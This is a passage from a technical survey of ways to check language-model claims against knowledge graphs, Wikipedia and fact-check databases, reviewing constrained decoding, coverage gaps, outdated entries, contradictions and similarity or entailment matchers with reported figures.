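*Constrained Entity Selection under Partial Knowledge for LLM-Based Knowledge Graph QA* (Kitzelmann, 2026) proposes an open-world alternative for incomplete graphs. Its checker takes a list of candidate answers and labels each condition in the question as satisfied, violated or unknown. It removes a candidate only if the graph shows a violation. If a user asks which drugs treat a disease without causing a given side effect, the checker removes a drug that the graph links to the side effect but keeps one with no recorded link to the disease.

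Kitzelmann tested this on Hetionet, a biomedical knowledge graph, with simulated candidate lists. For questions that excluded a side effect, the share of correct candidates rose from 17% to 62%. For questions that asked only which drugs treat a disease, it rose from 66% to 70%, because the checker could remove only candidates of the wrong type, such as non-drugs.

The checker kept every correct answer, even after Kitzelmann removed 10% of the relevant links from the graph. This also follows from the design, because Kitzelmann assumes that the graph contains no false facts, so the graph can never show that a correct answer violates a condition. His support scores imply that about 10% of the correct drugs no longer had a recorded link to the disease. A checker like the Licensing Oracle would have rejected those drugs.

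### Restricting the model to paths in a graph

A system can also use a knowledge graph to control what the model writes, much as PackMonitor restricts package names. In *Graph-constrained Reasoning*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2024) start from the people or things in the question and collect all graph paths of up to two links. They store these paths as a tree of permitted token sequences, and the model can write only a path from that tree.

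Once the path is complete, the system lifts the restriction and the model writes a possible answer. In the main experiments, the system produces ten paths with answers and passes them to a second, general-purpose model, which writes the final answer without any restriction.

Luo and colleagues describe the result as "zero hallucination", which they define as every generated path being in the graph. The restriction guarantees this. In their tests, 100% of the paths were in the graph, but they counted only questions that the system answered correctly, so the figure does not measure how often the answers were right. On a set of complex questions, even the better version of the system gave no correct answer 24% of the time.

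Removing the restriction on those complex questions hardly changed how often answers were correct, but the share of correct answers with a genuine path fell to 48.1%. In one example from a simpler question set, the unrestricted model wrote that the American football player JaMarcus Russell was born in Tampa, then correctly answered that he was from Mobile. The restriction therefore makes the stated reasoning more reliable. But the restriction does not apply to the possible answers or to how the second model combines them, as Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era*.

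Other systems apply the restriction to single facts. In *Decoding on Graphs* (2024), any triple the model writes must come from the graph, but the text between triples is unrestricted. *ReFactX* (2025) presents a similar method for Wikidata, in which the model includes facts from the graph in its reasoning. In both cases, the guarantee covers the triples but not the conclusions the model draws from them.

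Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, work out when a restriction on the answer itself helps. Let *p* be the probability that the unrestricted model gives the correct answer. At each step in writing that answer, add up the probabilities of all permitted tokens, then multiply these sums together to get *z*. If the restriction permits the correct answer, then:

probability of the correct answer under the restriction = *p* / *z*

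Since *z* is at most 1, the restriction cannot make the correct answer less likely if the graph contains it and the prompt and preceding reasoning stay the same. Suppose answers are one token long and a model gives the correct answer 40% of the time, another listed answer 35% of the time, and unlisted answers 25% of the time. Blocking the unlisted answers raises the probability of the correct one to 0.40 / 0.75, or about 53%. But if the correct answer is missing from the graph, its probability falls to zero, and the model has to give a wrong answer from the graph unless the system permits an "I don't know".

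A path can also consist entirely of true facts without proving the answer. When Luo and colleagues' system had to name the historian Niall Ferguson's wife, it followed a path from Ferguson to his son Thomas and from Thomas to his parent Ayaan Hirsi Ali. The answer was correct, but two people can have a child without being married. The Licensing Oracle would accept the answer only if the graph listed the marriage itself. This rule would block unsupported inferences of this kind, but also valid ones whose conclusions were not in the graph.

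## An encyclopaedia used as the list: missing, outdated and contradictory entries

The river checker covered one narrow subject, but people ask language models about almost anything. A checker for general claims needs a much broader list. The obvious candidates are Wikipedia, whose entries are sentences in articles, and Wikidata, whose entries are triples. Volunteers edit both, and nobody guarantees that either is complete.

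### Claims that Wikipedia does not settle

*LLMpedia* directly measures how much a Wikipedia check would block. The researchers had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, write an encyclopaedia from memory, without a search engine. It began with an article on the American engineer Vannevar Bush, then wrote articles on the people, places and things that article linked to, and continued this way for about a million articles.

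In a random sample of 1,000 of these articles, 567 had a Wikipedia article on the same subject. A second model, GPT-4.1-nano, extracted up to ten claims from each of these 567 and compared them with the Wikipedia article. On average, the Wikipedia article supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted 1.2%, and neither supported nor contradicted the other 30.5%.

A strict gate, which accepts only supported claims, would reject both of the last two groups:

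30.5% + 1.2% = 31.7%

Only 1.2 percentage points of this total are claims known to be false, or about one rejected claim in 26. A gate that blocked only contradicted claims would reject that 1.2%, but it would let through every claim that Wikipedia neither supports nor contradicts.

Nobody knows how many of the unsettled claims are true. A Wikipedia article leaves out many true details about its subject, and the judge saw only the subject's own article, so a missing fact may be elsewhere in Wikipedia. The article supported about 97% of the claims it settled, but that figure shouldn't be applied to the rest, which probably concern more obscure details, on which the model may be less accurate. On this evidence alone, the share of rejected claims that are true could be anywhere from zero to 96%.

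The judge also made mistakes. A human annotator reviewed 99 of its verdicts, 33 of each kind, and agreed with 29 of the "supported" verdicts, 27 of the "refuted" ones and 31 of the "insufficient" ones. If that sample is typical, about 12% of the claims this gate accepted were wrongly judged to be supported. The figures are only a rough guide, because the paper also reports that the annotator put 24 claims in the "refuted" class, which is impossible if the annotator agreed with 27 "refuted" verdicts.

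The gate's losses grow as subjects become more obscure. The table groups subjects by how many links separate them from the first article, with 200 sampled at each distance. Its last three columns cover only subjects that have a Wikipedia article.

| Links from the first article | Subjects with a Wikipedia article | Claims supported | Claims contradicted | Claims not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
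| 2 | 92% | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% |
| 3 | 84% | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% |
| 4 | 67% | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| 5 | 55.5% | 69.0% | 1.2% | 29.8% |
| 6 | 51% | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |

A strict gate would reject about 15% of claims at two links and 44% at six, although Wikipedia contradicts about the same share at both. Even for 1,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia articles, which cover very well-known subjects, the gate would reject about 14%.

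The loss also depends on which model writes the text. The researchers compared three models on samples from their first 120,000 articles. Wikipedia supported 78.6% of GPT-5-mini's claims, 77.6% of DeepSeek-V3's and 64.5% of Llama 3.3 70B's, so using it as the list would reject between 21% and 36% of claims, depending on the model. The rates differ partly because the models chose different subjects, and only 7.3% of all subjects appeared in all three collections. A developer who wants to know how many claims a Wikipedia gate would reject has to measure this on the model and questions the gate will handle.

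### Subjects with no entry at all

For the other 433 subjects in the random sample, or 43%, Wikipedia had no article. A strict gate would reject every claim about them. If each article counts equally, the gate would accept this share of all claims in the sample:

0.567 × 68.4% ≈ 38.8%

It would reject the other 61%, and many of these rejections would be wrong. Selected websites had usable pages on 311 of the missing subjects and supported 57.6% of the claims about them. These supported claims alone make up about 18% of the whole sample.

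Wikidata has similar gaps. In *GPTKB v1.5*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) describe a knowledge graph they built entirely from the memory of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They asked the model for triples about Vannevar Bush, then for triples about each new thing it named, until they had 100 million triples about 6.1 million subjects. Wikidata had entries for only 43% of the subjects, but web searches confirmed that 85.3% exist, so at least 42% were real and missing from Wikidata.

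A newer version used GPT-5.1 and took more care to separate different things with the same name. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) reports that it holds 38.4 million triples about 1.6 million entities, such as people and places. In a sample of 1,000 entities, 36.8% were missing from Wikidata. The researchers could verify 90.5% of the missing entities on the web and found no supporting evidence for 4.6%. The remaining 4.9% seemed likely to be real, but no source confirmed them.

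A checker that treated every name missing from Wikidata as an invention would flag 368 names in this sample. About 333 of them would belong to real things and at most 35 would be inventions, so fewer than one flag in ten would be correct.

These name checks do not measure whether the model's statements are true. The table gives the results for triples in both versions. In the newer version, the judges could also label a triple "implausible", but the table omits that class.

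| Version and judge | Triples checked | True | Plausible | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTKB v1.5, automated | 1,000 | 75.5% | 5.0% | 19.5% |
| GPTKB 2.0, human | 200 | 94.5% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| GPTKB 2.0, automated | 1,000 | 92.8% | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| GPTKB 2.0, automated, no descriptions | not stated | 80.0% | 10.3% | 7.7% |

The last row comes from *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026), a companion paper about the graph's website. In the newer graph, each subject has a short description, such as "a 2005 historical drama thriller film" for *Munich*. When the automated judge was not given these descriptions, it rated far fewer triples as true. The older graph has no descriptions, so much of its lower score may come from triples that were hard to interpret rather than from worse knowledge in the older model.

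A model may be accurate even on obscure subjects, so a missing Wikidata entry can be a poor guide to whether its statements are false. Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, checked 100 triples and 100 subjects at each distance from the starting point in the older graph. As the distance grew, the share of subjects in Wikidata fell, but the accuracy of the triples did not drop significantly.

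A list of names also misses most of the model's errors. Ghosh and colleagues examined 50 triples that they could not verify as correct. In 32 of them, the model had given a wrong value, usually one related to the right value. For example, it named William McKinley as the representative of Ohio's 7th congressional district, although he had represented the 17th. Both the person and the district exist, so checking the names would not catch the error.

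The partial completeness assumption cannot help with subjects that have no entry. A developer might fill these gaps with entries from a graph like GPTKB 2.0. That would add coverage, but on the human judge's figures up to 5.5% of the new entries would be wrong or unconfirmed. It would also introduce the same circularity as the river graph's model-written values. Hu and colleagues describe GPTKB 2.0 as an approximation of what the model believes, not a gold standard.

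### A true claim newer than the list

Some claims are missing because they only recently became known. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Anthropic's model Claude. A strict checker whose list predates the release will reject a model's claim that the hypothesis has been proved. If the list describes the hypothesis as unsolved, a checker that blocks only contradicted claims will reject it too.

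A proof checker can confirm the result without an entry stating that the theorem is true, because it tests whether each step of the proof follows from earlier ones by the rules of logic. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a program can check.

The formal statement in Lean must also mean the same as the Riemann hypothesis, or the program could correctly check a proof of something else. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had written a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, before the proof existed. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted that statement. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly the same statement,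 and several separately written proof checkers accepted the proof.

Rubinstein (2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*) ran his own check on his university's computers. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written checker found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations that the theorems rely on. Mathlib is also a long list of theorems, but users need not take them on trust, because Lean checks their proofs too.

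This way of confirming a new claim works only for claims that have a formal proof. It can establish that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but not that Alpöge released the proof on 20 November. A checker needs a record or other evidence for that claim, as for somebody's birthplace or job.

### Two ways a list goes out of date

As a fixed copy of a list ages, checking claims against it leads to false rejections of facts too new to be listed, as with the proof, and false acceptances of listed claims that are no longer true. An old package list causes mainly false rejections, because a package that exists today will usually still exist next year. An old encyclopaedia causes both errors, because many of its entries describe things that change.

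One outdated entry can cause both errors. If a list still names Lee as the mayor of a town after Khan has replaced Lee, the checker accepts the false claim that Lee is mayor and rejects the true claim that Khan is. The error the user sees depends on the model. A model trained before the change will probably name Lee, and the checker will accept the answer. A newer model, or one that can search the web, will probably name Khan, and the checker will reject the answer.

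A checker therefore catches a model's outdated claims only if the list is newer than the model's knowledge. Ghosh and colleagues used the dates in GPTKB v1.5 to see where GPT-4.1's knowledge ends. In the 232 triples with a death date in 2024, the number per month fell sharply by June, the model's reported training cut-off. A list from the same month would also lack most later changes, so it could not correct the model on them.

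Validity dates reduce both errors. Along with (town, mayor, Lee), the list stores when the fact began and ended, for example May 2019 to May 2025. The checker compares these dates with the date the claim is about, so it accepts "Lee was mayor in 2021" and rejects "Lee is mayor now". Without the end date, it would accept both claims, and it would wrongly reject the claim about 2021 if the list no longer had Lee's entry.

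The extractor has to keep the date for this to work. When a claim uses the present tense, "now" means the day the model wrote the answer, not the day somebody reads it.

An editor can add an end date only after learning that a fact has changed. To allow for changes that nobody has entered yet, the operator can give entries expiry dates, as Golden, Etzioni and Weld's software agent did with its records. After an entry expires, the checker should return "unknown" for claims about the present until somebody confirms the entry again. It can still use the entry for claims about the period when the fact was known to hold.

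### How fast a list decays

If a share *r* of a list's correct entries goes out of date each year, and nobody updates the list, then after *t* years:

share of entries still correct = (1 − *r*)^*t*

If a list of 10,000 entries is entirely correct on 1 January and 5% of the correct entries go out of date each year, 9,500 will still be correct after one year, 9,025 after two and about 8,574 after three. If accepted claims drew evenly on all entries, the share that rested on a wrong entry (*w* in the earlier limit on false acceptances) would rise from zero to about 14% in three years. To keep *w* below 1%, the operator would have to refresh the list about every 72 days.

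Some kinds of fact change much faster than others, which a single rate does not show. Suppose that 8,000 of the entries never change, such as birthplaces, and that 2,000 change at 25% a year, such as jobs and sports records. In the first year, 500 entries still go out of date. After three years, about 1,156 entries are wrong, all of them among the 2,000 changeable ones, 58% of which are out of date. If half of the accepted claims drew on changeable entries, *w* would reach 12.5% after one year. Refreshing the changeable entries every 12 days would keep more than 99% of them correct, and the other 8,000 would not need refreshing.

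The rate of 25% a year is realistic for facts that change often. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024, collected facts that had changed from one month to the next, and tracked whether they changed again. Their counts imply that 2.4% to 4% did so each month. If those rates continued for a year, 25% to 39% of the facts would change again. This is much higher than the rate for Wikipedia as a whole, because the researchers chose facts that had already changed once, and nearly a third of them concerned sports.

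### What one outdated passage does to an answer

A program can compare validity dates exactly, but many systems leave this to a language model that reads retrieved passages. HoH tests how well models perform when one of those passages is out of date.

To build the test, the researchers compared each Wikipedia article with the previous month's version and found the sentences that differed. Most edits do not change a fact, so they removed spelling corrections and similar edits, then used a small trained model to find the changes of fact. The model was right 96.8% of the time on a test set. For each change, Llama 3.1 70B wrote a question with a current and an outdated answer. This produced 96,124 questions, each with the sentences that support both answers. The researchers also kept every replaced answer with the date of the Wikipedia edit, which may be well after the event.

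They tested three open models on a selection of 10,000 questions. In one condition, the models received a passage with the current answer and two irrelevant passages on similar topics. In another, they also received a passage with the outdated answer. The prompt included the current date, the date of each passage and an instruction to prefer the most recent information. They counted wrong or misleading answers as harmful. In the remaining cases, the model responded that it was unsure.

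| Model | Correct, no outdated passage | Correct, one outdated passage | Harmful, no outdated passage | Harmful, one outdated passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0% | 80.8% | 4.3% | 14.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4% | 68.5% | 4.9% | 19.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.2% | 53.7% | 4.1% | 19.9% |

One outdated passage more than tripled the rate of harmful answers for every model, even though the current answer was also in the prompt. Adding more irrelevant passages had much less effect. With no outdated passage in the prompt, increasing the number of irrelevant passages from two to six lowered Llama 3.1 70B's share of correct answers by less than half a percentage point.

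The order of the passages also mattered, but its effect depended on the model. Llama 3.1 70B answered 88.0% of the questions correctly with the newest passage first and 74.4% with the oldest first. Qwen did better with the oldest first, answering 61.7% correctly, compared with 40.8% with the newest first. A developer therefore can't rely on one ordering to solve the problem.

Filtering out documents by age alone, before the model sees them, also discards good evidence, because an old document can still be correct. When the researchers made their search engine favor newer documents, the chance of an outdated document appearing in the top five results fell from 88% to 50%, but the chance of a document with the current answer appearing there also fell, from 87% to 70%.

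Without passages, Llama 3.1 70B abstained as unsure on 62% of questions and Qwen on 97%. Outdated evidence may therefore be worse than none for a system that can abstain, because it can turn an abstention into a confident mistake.

HoH tests question answering rather than claim checking, but a model that checks claims against retrieved passages must also determine which passage is current. The three models date from 2024, and today's much stronger models may handle dates better. But when entries have reliable validity dates, a developer can avoid the problem by using code to remove expired entries before they reach the model.

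### Entries that contradict each other

An encyclopaedia can also be wrong without being out of date. One way to find errors without other sources is to look for statements that contradict each other. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) did this for the English Wikipedia with a system called CLAIRE.

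CLAIRE takes one statement from Wikipedia and searches the rest of the encyclopaedia for evidence against it. It can run several searches, basing each new one on earlier results. It can also look up how two people or places with similar names differ, or get an explanation of a technical term. It then scores how likely the statement is to conflict with another, and a person makes the final decision.

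The researchers sampled 700 facts at random from a copy of Wikipedia dated 1 November 2024. CLAIRE flagged 44 of them, and people confirmed that 23 contradicted something else in Wikipedia. That is 3.3% of the sample, with a 99% confidence interval from 1.6% to 5.0%. The true rate is probably higher, because CLAIRE can miss contradictions.

The share of Wikipedia's facts that are false may be higher or lower than 3.3%, so the figure gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on *w*. When two statements conflict, the sampled one may be correct, and some conflicts come from different definitions of a term. The 3.3% also leaves out errors that no other article contradicts. Still, it shows that Wikipedia contains a substantial number of errors.

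To study the kinds of contradiction, the researchers built a separate collection of 955 facts, 331 of which conflicted with other parts of Wikipedia. They chose facts that were likely to conflict, so this share is not an estimate for Wikipedia as a whole. Of the conflicts, 54.7% involved numbers, and in 23.0% the numbers differed by only one. Many of those were years in historical articles. A checker that requires exact numbers will often run into such conflicts, but one that allows a difference of one will accept some wrong years.

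In one example, the article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer stated that his colleague Lúcio Costa was 29 in 1936, but Costa's own article gave his birth date as 27 February 1902, which would have made him 34. A checker that retrieved only one of these articles would accept the age that article supports and reject the other. If it retrieved both and accepted any claim with a match, it would accept both ages, even though they contradict each other.

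Contradictions also affect the tests used to measure checkers. FEVEROUS is a widely used set of claims with labels based on evidence from Wikipedia. Semnani and colleagues found that other parts of Wikipedia contradicted 7.3% of the claims FEVEROUS labels as supported. A checker that found the contradicting passage could lose marks for a reasonable verdict. In AmbigQA, a set of questions and answers also based on Wikipedia, 4.0% of examples had a contradiction.

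A checker could search for conflicting entries before it accepts a claim, and return "unknown" when it finds one. Returning "unknown" for all 44 facts that CLAIRE flagged in the random sample would withhold 6.3% of the sample, and nearly half of those 44 facts had no confirmed contradiction. CLAIRE often confused people with the same name, treated acceptable rounding as a conflict, or compared statements about different periods. Its verdicts were right 69.3% of the time on the test half of the 955 facts, which is not accurate enough for it to correct the list by itself.

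CLAIRE is more useful as an aid to the people who maintain the list. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors each spent 30 minutes looking for contradictions in one article with CLAIRE, and 30 minutes on a different article with any other tools they liked, including search engines and chatbots. They found 64.7% more contradictions per hour with CLAIRE. An editor can then check the original sources and correct whichever entry is wrong, which removes the error for every checker that later uses a newer copy of the encyclopaedia.

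## Matching a reworded claim to an entry on the list

The matcher can reject a true claim that is on the list because the entry is worded differently, and it can accept a false claim that closely resembles a true entry. A longer or newer list doesn't prevent either error.

### Four kinds of matcher

Suppose a list contains the entry "The Louvre admits visitors under 18 for free", and suppose everybody else has to pay. The matcher has to decide which new claims this entry supports.

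An exact-string matcher accepts a claim only if it matches an entry on the list character for character. This works for package names, but in prose one different word can cause a false rejection.

An alias matcher first replaces alternative names with a standard one, using a table that lists, for example, "Musée du Louvre" under "Louvre". The table of Python import names is another example. Some names belong to more than one thing, so many systems add entity linking, which uses the surrounding text to pick the likely one. In an article about the United Arab Emirates, "the Louvre" may be the Louvre Abu Dhabi.

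An embedding matcher uses a model that turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with related content get similar vectors. It then compares the claim's vector *a* with the entry's vector *b*:

cosine similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

Here *a* · *b* is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers, and |*a*| is the length of *a*. The similarity is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. The matcher accepts the claim if the similarity reaches a threshold the developer chose.

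An entailment matcher checks whether the claim must be true if the entry is true. It can be a small model trained for this task or a general language model given instructions.

| Claim | Does the entry support it? | Exact string | Aliases | Embedding | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Musée du Louvre admits visitors under 18 for free | Yes | Rejects | Accepts | High score | Accepts |
| Nobody under 18 pays to enter the Louvre | Yes | Rejects | Rejects | Often a lower score | Accepts |
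| The Louvre admits visitors under 28 for free | No | Rejects | Rejects | High score | Rejects |
| The Louvre does not admit visitors under 18 for free | No | Rejects | Rejects | High score | Rejects |
| The Louvre admits visitors for free | No | Rejects | Rejects | High score | Rejects if it notices the missing condition |

The last column describes an entailment model that works as intended. Real ones make mistakes, especially with dropped conditions.

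Another weakness of cosine similarity is that it is the same in both directions. If the list included the statement that the Louvre admits all visitors for free, it would follow that visitors under 18 enter for free, but free entry for under-18s doesn't imply free entry for everyone. An embedding matcher either accepts both inferences or rejects both, while an entailment model can tell them apart.

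### What moving the threshold does

Word overlap is a simpler similarity score than cosine and makes the effect of a threshold easy to see. It is the number of distinct words that two sentences share, divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either. The table shows each claim's overlap with the Louvre entry and the verdict at three thresholds.

| Claim | Overlap | Threshold 0.79 | Threshold 0.70 | Threshold 0.30 |
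|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other name (true) | 0.80 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Changed number (false) | 0.78 | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| Dropped condition (false) | 0.75 | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| Negation (false) | 0.64 | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| Paraphrase (true) | 0.33 | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |

With the threshold at 0.79, the matcher makes one false rejection and no false acceptances. If the developer lowered the threshold enough to recognise the paraphrase, all three false claims would also pass.

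Embeddings capture some meaning as well as wording, but they can fail in the same way. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a long sentence about grants for Fulbright scholars. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gives a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original, while negating the sentence gives 0.98. A threshold of 0.97 would reject the harmless change and accept the negation. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) attributes the problem to how embedding models learn the meaning of a word from the words around it. "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" share nearly all their words. Extra training on artificial examples of negation significantly improved results on negation tests.

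People tend to reverse a statement by changing a word or two and to restate it by replacing most of the words. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026), an audit of similarity thresholds in AI agent systems, found an average word overlap of about 0.72 between statements and their reversals, and 0.06 between statements and faithful restatements. On one set of 40 examples, cosine similarity ranked texts correctly in about 27% of comparisons, compared with 50% expected by chance. According to the audit, such tests make embeddings look worse than they are, because they don't separate changes of meaning from changes of wording. A fair test would also include reversals in new words and restatements in nearly the same words. But a checker has to handle claims as people and models write them, and reversals in similar words and restatements in different words are common there.

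Many systems therefore use a similarity score only to find candidates and leave the decision to a language model. *MedProbeBench* (2026), a test of AI-written medical guidelines, accepts a match directly if the word overlap is at least 0.85 and sends every other pair to a language model. Its designers consider this threshold conservative and expect it to have little effect on the overall scores, since the model decides most pairs. But the same threshold would be risky in a checker that has to block individual errors. In a claim with 13 or more different words, changing one number leaves an overlap of at least 12/14, or 0.86, so the false claim would pass without reaching the model. Inserting "not" has the same effect in a claim of only six words.

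### Matching posts to earlier fact-checks

The largest tests of matching come from fact-checking. The same false claim often reappears in other words and other languages, so fact-checkers want to know whether someone has already examined it. Their list is a database of claims with published verdicts. A match lets them reuse the earlier verdict, which is often "false", so a match does not mean that the claim is true. A wrong match gives the claim a verdict that belongs to a different one.

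*SemEval-2025 Task 7* (Peng, Moro and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 31 teams built systems to match social media posts to fact-checked claims. The training data came from a collection of about 206,000 claims and 28,000 posts. Professional fact-checkers had linked each post to at least one claim, so the links are reliable, though many valid ones are missing. A post and its matching claim can be worded very differently. For example, one German post argues that a turnout below 50% would make the "occupier statute" invalid, and the matching claim is "Germany is an occupied country".

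In the same-language part of the test, systems had to match 4,276 posts in ten languages to a list of 260,880 claims. Two of the languages, Polish and Turkish, did not appear in the training data. In the cross-language part, systems had to match 4,000 posts in 14 languages to a list of 272,447 claims, and the right claim could be in any of 11 languages. Each system returned ten claims per post. The score, success@10, is the share of posts for which at least one of the ten was right.

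| System | Same language | Across languages |
|---|---|---|
| PINGAN AI, the winning team | 96.0% | 85.9% |
| RACAI, the best cross-language team to publish its method | 93.8% | 82.5% |
| Multilingual E5, an embedding model without extra training | 85.9% | 63.7% |
| BM25, a keyword search on English translations | 81.2% | 60.3% |

RACAI further trained an embedding model on pairs of posts and claims, moving each post's vector closer to the right claim's and away from those of wrong claims. Several other teams did the same and added "hard negatives", which are wrong claims that closely resemble the right one. TIFIN India translated everything into English, retrieved 50 candidates with an embedding model, and had a language model reorder them. Its same-language score was almost identical to RACAI's, so translation was not essential.

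The averages combine tests of very different difficulty. The winning team scored 100% on Malay and 99.5% on Thai, but the lists for those languages had only 686 and 583 claims. It scored 91.6% on English, where the list had 145,287 claims. A longer list contains more entries that resemble the right one, which probably explains part of the gap. The cross-language score mostly reflects pairs that involve English. Hindi posts with English claims alone make up 44% of the test pairs, so the score is weak evidence about pairs such as Thai posts with Polish claims.

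### From a ranking to a decision

A checker has to choose one entry or none, so a 96% score for finding the right entry among ten does not show that it can safely accept a match. *Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (Vykopal, Karamolegkou and colleagues, 2025) tested Multilingual E5 on 1,239 pairs from the same collection. The model placed a right claim in the top ten for 82.9% of posts, but in first place for only 38.8%. Some of the other first-place results may have been valid matches not recorded in the data, but probably not enough to make the top result safe to accept.

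Results are similar for matching posts to scientific papers. In a 2026 competition described in *SciClaimSeekers at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), a keyword search ranked the right paper first for 44.9% of the English test posts and in the top five for 58.6%.

The SemEval test also doesn't measure whether a system can recognise that the list has no match. Every post has at least one right entry, and the scoring doesn't penalise a system for returning nine wrong claims alongside a right one. A closed-world checker needs this ability because it rejects a claim only when it finds no matching entry.

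The similarity score does not reliably show whether an entry matches the claim either. For Multilingual E5, the top results scored between about 0.8 and 1.0 whether or not they were relevant. A fragment of JavaScript code that had got into the database came first more often than any other entry. It was the closest match for 12 posts, with an average similarity of 0.81.

A threshold does less harm when a person makes the final decision. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a tool that searches a database of debunked claims and shows the user any match with a score above 40, along with a link to the original article. The user can read the article and ignore an irrelevant match, a safeguard that an automatic checker lacks.

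*Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025) tests the decision to accept a candidate claim as a match. The researchers used Multilingual E5 to find candidate claims in 20 languages and 20 language combinations. Six people judged 16,000 pairs of posts and claims and found only 16% relevant. Seven open language models then judged the same pairs, with several kinds of prompt.

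The table shows some of the results. The last column applies each model's error rates to a set in which 16% of the pairs are relevant.

| Model and prompt | Irrelevant pairs accepted | Relevant pairs rejected | Accepted pairs that are relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B, task description | 36% | 2% | 34% |
| Mistral Large, task description | 23% | 4% | 44% |
| Mistral Large, description and ten examples | 9% | 19% | 63% |
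| Command R+, question only | 3% | 51% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, description and ten examples | 3% | 79% | 57% |

Giving Mistral Large examples made it accept fewer irrelevant pairs and reject more relevant ones, much as raising a threshold would. Command R+, given only the question, rejected half of the relevant pairs, and about a quarter of the pairs it accepted were still irrelevant.

"Relevant" is also a looser standard than a closed-world checker needs. The judges counted a fact-checked claim as relevant if the post implied it and it could help verify the post. A fact-checked claim can meet this standard even if the post makes other claims that the fact-check does not cover.

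The researchers examined 420 of the models' mistakes and found that in about 65% of them, the model matched two claims because they shared a topic. In one example, a post reported that only nine of 75 vaccinated residents of a care home were still alive. The candidate claim was that 70% of people in hospital with Covid-19 were fully vaccinated. Llama 3.1 70B identified that the post was about deaths and the candidate claim was about hospital admissions, but still classified them as a match because both questioned the vaccine.

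These models all date from 2024, and newer ones can do better. When Vykopal, Karamolegkou and colleagues had Qwen3 8B filter the E5 results, the share of posts with the right claim in first place rose from 38.8% to 63.1%. Filtering can also remove the right answer. In *A Generative-AI-Driven Claim Retrieval System Capable of Detecting and Retrieving Claims* (2025), between about 25% and 48.6% of posts, depending on the model, had no correct fact-check left after filtering, though in some cases the earlier search had already missed it.

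### How well entailment checkers decide

Results are better when the instructions define a match strictly. *FactReview* (2026) describes a system that reviews scientific papers and a procedure for comparing the system's claims with a reference set. A similarity search finds candidate pairs, and a separate step checks whether the two statements express the same proposition under the same conditions. A result that holds only under narrow conditions does not match a broader claim if the missing conditions could change whether the claim is true. An audit of 600 candidate pairs found a precision of 96.4% and a recall of 94.1%. The procedure compares claims only within one paper, which is much easier than searching a list of 260,000 entries.

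An entailment checker that outputs a probability still needs a threshold. *DecomposeRL* (2026) applied MiniCheck-7B, a model trained to check claims against documents, to 76,000 claims. The researchers had already removed claims worded very closely to the evidence, which are trivial to check. For 68.1% of the remaining claims, MiniCheck gave the correct verdict a probability between 0.3 and 0.8. A modest shift in the threshold could change many of these verdicts. The selection favoured difficult claims with several pieces of evidence, so the share would be lower on simple facts.

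Some systems grade a match instead of giving a yes or no. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) has a language model rate how fully an earlier claim covers a new one, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (full coverage). Grade 4 means strong coverage with minor details missing. A checker that accepted grade 4 would recognise more rewordings, but "under 18" in the Louvre entry could count as a minor detail.

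### Claims that are only partly supported

Dropped and altered conditions are hard to detect, even for models that do well on standard tests. In their April 2026 study, Liu, Rao and colleagues give the example of a breast cancer trial open only to Japanese women whose tumour is larger than 2 cm and tests positive for a protein called HER2. The test claim gets the disease and the tumour size right, but adds that women can enrol "regardless of their geographic or ethnic background". A checker that confirms only the medical conditions will accept the claim.

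The researchers call this shortcut salient-constraint checking. It tests only the condition that a single piece of evidence addresses most directly, whereas their closed-world rule requires support for every condition.

Standard tests can't distinguish a model that checks the whole claim from one that checks only its most prominent part, such as a number or a name. The false claims in these tests usually have that part changed, so a model can reject them and score highly without checking the rest.

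To separate them, Liu, Rao and colleagues built mixed claims whose prominent part is true, which they call compositionally infeasible claims. They started from true claims in three existing tests, which use clinical trial reports, scientific tables and charts. For each claim, GPT-5-mini wrote five facts taken directly from the evidence, three statements that each combine at least two of those facts, and three conclusions that each combine at least two of the statements. It then altered one statement or conclusion, left the five facts unchanged, and wrote a false claim from the result. One of the researchers checked the claims by hand and kept 203 about trials, 200 about tables and 180 about charts.

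The results for clinical trials, where both the claim and the evidence are prose, were:

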